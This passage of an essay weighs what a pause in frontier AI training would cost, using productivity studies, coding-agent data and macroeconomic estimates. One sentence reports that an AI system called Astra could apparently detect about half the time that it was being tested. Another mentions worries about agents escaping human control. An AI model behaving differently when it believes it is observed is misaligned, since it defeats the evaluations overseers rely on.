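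AI Futures Project's favourite option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level, such as 1 percent a month. Companies could still advance when they had a strong case that it was safe, and society would have more time to use highly capable AIs for safety research and other purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, whereas AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for a later stage, when the AIs are good enough to help. It therefore expects substantial benefits from models nobody has built yet, and can't also claim that frontier training adds little.

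The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would also move compute and talent to inference and new applications, but only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. It warns that slowing AI down could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the institute's tests for any measure, which include slowing diffusion as little as possible and not creating a regulator that could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

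### Tools without autonomy

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent such systems, partly through hard limits on the computation used to train and run them. He would encourage AI that lacks at least one of the three, which he calls tool AI. AlphaFold, for example, is very capable but only predicts molecular structures when someone runs it, while a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre believes that tools can supply most of what people want from AI, including new medicines.

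His distinction fits the record of narrow scientific AI well. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a chatbot becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a program that lets it act on its own answers. That requires no new training, so a limit on training alone wouldn't prevent it. Autonomy is also worth a lot to users. An assistant that can fix a fault in a company's software overnight saves more labour than one that needs an engineer to approve each step, and a rule that allowed only the second would give up those extra savings.

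### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei favours pacing, but he expects the largest medical gains to come from AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and guessed they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He said he meant AI that designs and directs experiments as a biologist would, rather than a better tool for analysing data. Such an AI would be very close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

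On this view, training dependence in medicine is close to 1, and any delay means lives lost. Amodei still accepts a short delay so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted by Homeland Security News Wire. Someone who thinks the gains can be kept while frontier training is limited would say that such a delay causes hardly any loss.

He doesn't expect the delay to be long. According to *Who Can Say No?*, he thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. His plan also relies on rival companies coordinating, and The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether US antitrust law would treat that as a cartel restricting output. Such a cartel could raise prices for existing models as well as delay new ones.

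Aguirre can cite AlphaFold as a tool that has already helped biologists. Amodei has no comparable example because nobody has built the AI he describes, so its lack of past gains is not evidence that it would fail.

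## The view that past gains say little about the price of a pause

Nobody can observe the gains or harms of an AI that doesn't exist yet, so both sides argue from existing AI. Skeptics of restraint extrapolate from AI's gains so far, and advocates reply that people can keep those gains without a new model. A third group doubts that these gains can settle the debate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to stating this view directly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that there is "no reliable way to quantify the benefits we forego" when a policy restricts the availability of AI. They think the probability of catastrophe is just as hard to estimate, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The Oxford economists Carl Benedikt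 Frey and Ian Goldin write about growth rather than pauses, but their account of the obstacles to AI's benefits supports a similar doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society through the same slow stages as earlier technologies, including major ones such as electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and society gradually reorganises around them. They argue that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy AI, so how fast companies develop it matters much less than either camp supposes. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly.

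### Average and marginal gains

The average gain from AI is the total benefit so far divided by the number of models that produced it. The marginal gain is what one more model would add, and a pause gives up marginal gains.

The gains AI has already brought can differ greatly from the gains a pause would forgo, as in software engineering. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that the work divides roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and answering for it. AI has mostly sped up the writing. Suppose a job takes 90 hours, with 30 for each part, and existing models cut the writing to 6 hours. The job now takes 66 hours, so output per hour has risen by 36 percent. A new model that wrote the code instantly would save only the last 6 hours and raise output per hour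 by a further 10 percent.

But the next model could also add more than all its predecessors combined. If it left the writing at 6 hours and halved the time for deciding and delivering, the job would take 36 hours and output per hour would rise by 83 percent. Mounk raised this possibility in the interview, asking why AI agents shouldn't learn within three, five or ten years to choose worthwhile problems and test code reliably. Narayanan thinks a human still has to be accountable for the result, and says that the time engineers spend on deciding and delivering has, if anything, grown. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize another of their essays as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They may be right, but the 36 percent gain isn't evidence for that claim, because it is equally compatible with a next gain of 10 percent or 83 percent.

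Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, thinks most businesses would gain little from the next model for now. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, he contrasts OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts with his own bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. He asks why companies devote so much compute to models that only a few customers can use fully. But the gain can be large even with few users, because if one of them is a laboratory that finds a drug, everyone who takes the drug benefits.

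Goldin puts an upper bound on the gains instead. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, he argues that AI will do little for productivity in construction, hospitality or the care of children and old people. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so even if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by "only 20 percent". That is still a large gain, equal to about nine years of growth at 2 percent a year. The calculation covers all of AI's effects and doesn't separate the gains from existing models from those of later ones.

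### How long gains take to appear

The benefits economists can measure today come largely from what people have done with older models. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification, as studied by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

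The delay can be just as long for software where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most used statistical techniques that are decades old. There is good reason for caution. Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a related obstacle: some AI products have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

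The obstacle Frey describes is what he calls the verification tax. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that wherever someone is answerable for the outcome, AI's output is only a draft, so the net gain is the time it saves minus the time spent checking it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers noticed them. Better models may make fewer errors, but Frey expects each error to do more damage as AI systems start moving money and changing code on their own. He wants audit trails and clear standards for checking, but doubts that institutions can develop them as fast as companies release models. Goldin adds that faster AI progress requires power grids, schools and business practices to modernise faster, while investment rates in Britain and the United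 States are flat or falling.

How much would be lost in a pause depends on why diffusion is slow. Suppose each model takes eight years to have its full effect, and firms can work on several generations of models at once. A two-year halt to training then delays every later gain by two years. Slow diffusion only makes the loss appear later. Now suppose that firms can absorb only so much change each year and already have several years' worth waiting. They then lose almost nothing from a two-year halt, because they are still working through the backlog when training resumes.

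The obstacles Frey describes mostly create a backlog, since a compliance department that hasn't yet approved one AI system can't do much with the next. A software team that switches to each new model within days has a much smaller backlog.

A pause might speed up diffusion. The Taipei Times (2024) cited the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work on the "productivity paradox", in which output often stalls or drops when a major technology arrives and surges only later. It argued that a pause would give firms more room to make the investments needed for that surge. This is plausible, because a firm may hesitate to rebuild its procedures around a model that will be out of date in six months. Rajan makes a similar case for building data centres more slowly, which would give employers time to redesign jobs instead of just cutting them. But he also expects slower building to raise the cost of using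 AI, which would deter some employers.

The same delay would make it hard to measure the losses from a pause while it lasted. If better models take years to affect output, the statistics at the end of a two-year halt would show hardly any loss, even if a large one was still to come.

### When good news is also bad news

If a discovery shows AI to be both more useful and more dangerous, a pause would forgo more benefits but could also prevent more harm. Goldin, for example, credits AI with extraordinary breakthroughs but also worries about an AI-engineered pandemic and agents that escape human control.

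In a made-up example, AI becomes very powerful in a "strong AI" world and stays much less powerful in a "weak AI" world, and the two worlds are equally likely at first. A pause would forgo 10 units of benefit and avert 15 units of expected harm in the strong world, but would forgo 1 unit and avert 0.5 in the weak world. The expected forgone benefit is therefore 5.5 units (half of 10 plus half of 1), and the expected averted harm is 7.75 units (half of 15 plus half of 0.5). A series of impressive AI discoveries then raises the probability of the strong world to 80 percent. The table also gives the results if the pause would avert only 5 units of harm in the strong world.

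| Harm averted in the strong world | Probability of the strong world | Forgone benefit | Averted harm | Net value of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 5.5 | 7.75 | +2.25 |
| 15 | 80% | 8.2 | 12.1 | +3.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.5 | 2.75 | −2.75 |
| 5 | 80% | 8.2 | 4.1 | −4.1 |

In both cases, the discoveries raise the expected benefit forgone by pausing by 2.7 units. With 15 units of harm at stake, they strengthen the case for the pause because the expected harm averted rises by even more. With 5 units at stake, they strengthen the case against it. The discoveries favour the pause only when the harm at stake exceeds 9.5 units. The forgone benefit is 9 units larger in the strong world than in the weak one, so the averted harm must differ by more than 9 units between the two.

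This may help explain why AI's successes haven't brought the two camps together. Someone who puts the harm at 15 and someone who puts it at 5 can agree about every discovery, yet the gap between their estimates of the pause's net value still grows from 5 units to 8.

The example assumes lives, money and catastrophe can be measured in the same units, which is a problem for formal models of growth and extinction risk too. It also assumes the pause prevents the harm. If half of the 15 units of harm would happen later anyway, the pause averts only 7.5, which is below the dividing line, and the discoveries count against the pause.

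Another assumption is that the discoveries change only the probability of the strong world, not how dangerous it would be. Years of powerful AI without a serious accident would be a reason to lower the 15. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such experience when they argue that a system which dangerously misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. That is reasonable for a system that behaves the same way in both kinds of job, but less reassuring for Astra, which, according to Rodriguez, could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

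### Gains that reveal little about danger

The jump from 50 to 80 percent is also large. By Bayes' rule, the discoveries would have to be four times as likely in the strong world as in the weak one to justify it, and many of AI's gains are not. A program that reliably caught sepsis early could save thousands of lives in either world, so we would learn little from it about whether a future AI might escape control.

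Gains like this can count against restraint, as skeptics claim. Suppose we learn from a run of such tools that the pause would forgo 3 more units of benefit in both worlds. With even odds of each world and 15 units of harm in the strong one, the forgone benefit rises from 5.5 to 8.5 while the averted harm stays at 7.75, so the pause is no longer worthwhile. But this argument works only if the pause would stop the next such tools, and a limit on frontier training would leave many narrow medical programs unaffected.

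Gains from general-purpose models are harder to classify. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discuss what would be lost in cancer cures and vibe-coding projects, which are programs people make by telling a model what they want, during an eighteen-month pause. Vibe coding is a sign of general skill with software, which is also useful for hacking, but people can do plenty of it with existing models. A cancer cure that only a new frontier model could find would be a harder case. A pause would delay the cure, and patients would die as a result, but a model with that much skill in biology might also help someone make a weapon.

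### Deciding without an estimate

Legislators still have to decide when they can't estimate either side of the tradeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that they avoid restrictions people could reasonably reject, and choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whatever AI turns out to be. They favor resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for instance, tighten the screening of synthetic biology orders and help hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software. They oppose nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, because it concentrates the market and leaves everyone dependent on a single barrier.

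Their default isn't neutral. An advocate of restraint who is equally unsure of the numbers could reply that companies shouldn't expose everyone to a risk that reasonable people reject.

One can also accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economics without accepting their policy. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal. By their account, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks the risks justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

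This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the speed of development matters little. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of a model and criminals need ten days, delaying the model by a few months sacrifices few benefits and gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this argument, since they think evaluating models before release could help defenders if governments did it well. They object to going further because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Nonproliferation could therefore give defenders a few extra months at most, and governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain it.

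The estimate of a few months applies when some developers hold back and others continue. An international pause that inspectors could verify would also stop the developers of open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such a broad pause, because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper.

They also point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages because it feared encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official who had judged the restrictions by what encryption had already done for the public would have greatly underestimated how much public benefit they could prevent.

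## Measured gains among workers and firms

The formula for the cost of a pause starts with *a*, the percentage points that AI adds to output each year. Economists can estimate it by measuring how much faster people work with AI, and then how much more their employers produce and sell. They have studied workers' speed much more than employers' output and sales. Most recent studies are about software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools log nearly everything they do.

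### The early trials

In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing jobs, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant at different times for different agents. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices gained the most, and the best agents gained very little.

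The first of these results is causal because the study used random assignment. When people choose whether to use AI, the keen and the skilled may start first, so a simple comparison of users and non-users can't separate the tool's effect from differences between the people. A staggered introduction, as in the second study, works nearly as well if the timing is unrelated to how the agents were already performing.

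Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers given an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26 percent more tasks, though the margin of error runs from roughly 6 to 46 percent.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

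An opinion piece in The National, written after Amodei's September essay, still cites that slowdown to argue that businesses need time to absorb AI more than they need better models. But METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

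METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

A developer's choice of which tasks to submit to a trial can change the measured time saving. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. If the developer submits all ten, the measured saving is 27.5 percent. If the developer holds back the three on which AI helps most, it is 5 percent.

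METR has also tried methods that require fewer resources, and they produce much larger estimates of AI's gains. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in January 2026, and used a language model to estimate how long an engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time taken with Claude Code. In a survey of 349 technical workers that spring, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

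Neither method has a comparison group. The transcripts cover only jobs that people chose to give to Claude Code. The survey asks people to imagine their work without AI, and the developers in the first trial did this badly. METR's staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

### Coding agents inside companies

Coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, spread through software companies in late 2025 and early 2026. Researchers usually measure their effect in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before merging.

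In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had moved to Claude Code and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

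AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the target itself. It identifies AI's causal effect if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if developers tended to start using AI in the same month that they decided to work harder.

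The main estimate from this method is that developers in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. Two stricter versions compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They estimate average effects of about 14 and 18 percent over the whole period, and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these versions understate the effect because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than a result of AI. The true effect could lie anywhere between these estimates, but the headline figure of 2.09 almost certainly overstates it.

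The company was also a favourable setting for finding gains. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and by April 2026 Claude Code cost it 856 dollars per developer a month, or about 19 dollars per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's salary. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. A bank that runs on software from the 1990s may well gain less.

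*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or a similar agent in early 2026 merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain is in addition to any from those tools. But they chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who already produced a lot of code were more likely to do so, which the researchers had to correct for. DX, which sells productivity software to engineering departments, found that pull requests increased by only 10 to 15 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

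### From code to customers

A pull request has to pass through further stages before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

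| What developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer may install an agent because a big project is about to start, and would have written more code that month even without it. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were speeding up beforehand, but that can't rule out a change that began in the same week. Such a bias would probably inflate every row of the table, so the decline down the rows is more trustworthy than any single number.

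Some of the decline comes from the tasks people choose. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33 percent. But the engineer now writes eight pull requests a day along with the same four documents. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain is 50 percent.

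The gain in value lies between the two, because before AI the engineer didn't find the extra pull requests worth an hour each. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41 percent. In a second example, AI makes pull requests five times faster, and the gains are 67 percent on the old work, 200 percent on the new work and 124 percent in value. So the faster AI gets, the more time savings can overstate its value. METR calls the worst cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

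Then there is the rest of the job, which Narayanan put at about two thirds. One company's Claude Code users, surveyed for *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), reported gains on coding tasks, which likewise make up only 30 to 40 percent of the time on a software project. Demirer and colleagues estimate how badly the remainder holds output back. They treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human work needed to finish it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is very low. If the two have equal weight, output at a stage is:

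output = (½ × *c*⁻³ + ½ × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the code that arrives and *h* is the human work, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *c* rises to 2.8 while *h* stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even if *c* becomes infinite, output rises only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption. Different weights would change the limit, but output would still have one unless the human work sped up too.

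At the company He and colleagues studied, this human part was review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar lack of review in open-source projects, where 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

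The company keeps more of the time it saves when it checks code less, provided the code is sound. So far it has not had to undo a larger share of its changes. But a security hole or a module that nobody understands can take years to cause trouble, and the company would then have to use some of the saved time for repairs.

Review queues also complicate the experiments. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a team gets AI and sends the other half twice as many pull requests to review. The second group then has less time to write code, so the trial compares AI users with colleagues whom AI has slowed down and overstates the gain to the team. Assigning whole companies at random would solve this, but few would agree to wait for AI.

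The last step is finding users. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps multiplied from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover them. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, which could account for some of the missing gain.

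### Saved time, pay and company results

Outside software, researchers can rarely follow a product from one stage to the next, but they can look at pay and at what managers report. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked official pay records to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accountancy, journalism and teaching. An earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saving at 3 percent, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

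An employer gains from that hour only if the worker does something useful with it. In the survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, but the survey can't show how much those tasks were worth. Some users also had new duties because of AI, such as checking its output or drafting rules for its use.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and found no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used chatbots every day. Their estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent. This is good evidence about pay but weaker evidence about productivity, because pay would also stay flat if employers kept the gains or passed them on to customers. The researchers had no data on company revenue after 2022, and their pay records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide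 use.

Most managers have not noticed much effect from AI either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The paper's revised abstract gives the share reporting no effect as nine in ten. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

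American finance chiefs gave higher figures. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 750 executives about AI's effects on their companies. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* gives an average labour productivity gain of 1.8 percent in 2025 and an expected gain of 3 percent in 2026. If firms everywhere did as well as these executives expect, *a* would be between half a point and three points a year.

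None of these surveys can establish what AI caused. An executive can see the company's revenue per employee but not what it would have been without AI, and new products, price changes and staff turnover can easily hide a change of 1 or 2 percent. Many of those who reported no effect may have been unable to see one. But people who have just approved a large AI budget have some motive to believe it is paying off. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge the effect on national productivity to be small so far.

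### Results from last year's models

All of these data predate Astra, and most predate the agents of early 2026. The gains have probably grown since. On GitHub, autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent, and adding both kinds of agent brought the total increase to 180 percent. METR's returning developers went from a 19 percent slowdown to an apparent 18 percent time saving within a year, though there were only ten of them.

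Results are difficult to compare between years because researchers rarely use the same measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study uses only five.

A study by He and colleagues found that AI's effect on a developer's output grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine. They could not tell how much of this growth came from experience and how much from better models. When they tested for a jump after a made-up model release in August 2025, a month with no real release, they found an effect as large as those after real ones. The distinction between experience and better models matters for a pause because developers would keep gaining experience with existing models even if nobody trained new ones.

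The steepest recent rise is at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been only 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, so a study that stopped there would have missed most of the increase. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the code was worth. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else has become faster, a standard economic model gives:

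gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that it uses 1.83 times as many lines. If so, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to about 2.1-fold. His best guess for the gain is around 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree. Research as a whole speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power. By one estimate that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

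Anthropic's staff build the tools they use and get new models early, so other firms are unlikely to see the same gain soon. Anthropic's gain is also hard to use as an argument against restraint, because Amodei gave faster AI research as one of his reasons for slowing down.

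## From time saved to national output

Anthropic's programmers are a minute part of the economy, and most people do work that AI has not yet sped up much. To get from studies of particular jobs to *a*, economists need to know how much of the economy resembles those jobs. Their usual method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

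Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Making a task cheaper raises it in proportion to the task's share of the economy's costs. If paperwork makes up 5 percent of all costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 1 percent fewer resources.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, applied the formula to AI in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He started from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially, and calculated that these exposed tasks make up 19.9 percent of the economy. Another study had found that automation would save employers more than it cost for 23 percent of exposed tasks, so he multiplied the two figures and got 4.6 percent of the economy.

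For the saving, he averaged the early trials of ChatGPT for writing and of an AI assistant for customer support, which gave 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The gain over ten years is then:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

An early draft estimated 0.71 percent, and the published version gave 0.66 percent as an upper limit. Acemoglu thinks even that may be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent. GDP would rise by more than productivity, since cheaper tasks also make it worthwhile to invest in equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, which would make *a* between 0.11 and 0.16 points a year.

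### How Goldman Sachs gets a much larger number

In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year in the decade after most firms had adopted it. A year later the bank forecast that over the next ten years, including the slow years of adoption, AI would automate a quarter of all work tasks, raising productivity by 9 percent and GDP by 6.1 percent.

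Goldman Sachs's 9 percent forecast can be expressed with Acemoglu's formula, although Goldman Sachs did not use it. If AI affects 25 percent of tasks, an average saving of 36 percent on those tasks would produce the 9 percent. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
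| 19.9% (all his exposed tasks) | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 25% (Goldman Sachs) | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 36% (implied by its forecast) | 9% |

The two sides nearly agree on how many tasks AI could do. They differ most on how many of those tasks employers will find worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where an employer often had to pay for a custom-built system. A firm can rent a language model for a few dollars, so 23 percent is probably too low for office work. But the firm must also pay to fit the model into its own systems. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, separates that cost from the cost of running AI. The chips that run AI have become much cheaper per unit of computing, but the cost of fitting it in is hard to observe.

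The rest of the difference comes from what each estimate counts as savings. Goldman Sachs includes what people produce after AI frees them for other work, including work that doesn't exist yet. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the four ways AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's own model. His 0.66 percent estimate covers two of them, further automation and help with tasks that people still do. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks and products.

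Some evidence suggests that the omission matters. The American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported gains that came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. But a firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own sales without adding much to national output.

Other economists have made similar calculations with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with a range of published inputs and got 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, or a total of 1.5 percent by 2035, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's researchers estimated time savings from conversations with Claude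 and calculated a gain of 1.8 points a year, which they lowered to a little over 1 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails.

All of these estimates depend on the models available when their inputs were chosen. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) points out that Acemoglu's conclusion is about the tasks that current models are meant to perform. Acemoglu's trials used models from 2023 or earlier, and coding agents now save far more than 27 percent of the time on some tasks. But doubling the saving in his estimate would raise the result only to 1.3 percent, so the share of tasks matters more.

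The formula also describes a one-time gain. After the affected tasks have become cheaper, growth returns to its old rate. *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on a Fed staff paper that considered whether AI might be like the light bulb, which lengthened the usable day only once. The other possibilities in the paper's title are the dynamo, which led to decades of further inventions, and the microscope, which helped scientists make discoveries. If AI turns out to be like either of those, a formula based on today's tasks will leave out most of its value.

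### Investment, productivity and free services

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds a use for it, so the boom in data centres does not prove that AI is enriching the economy, though people often cite it as proof. If a company spends 10 billion dollars on a data centre in Ohio, including 7 billion on imported chips, investment rises by 10 billion, statisticians subtract the 7 billion of imports, and GDP rises by 3 billion in the year of construction. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. The boom also uses up resources. Carollo and colleagues found that price rises for memory chips, software and similar goods were large enough to push up headline inflation.

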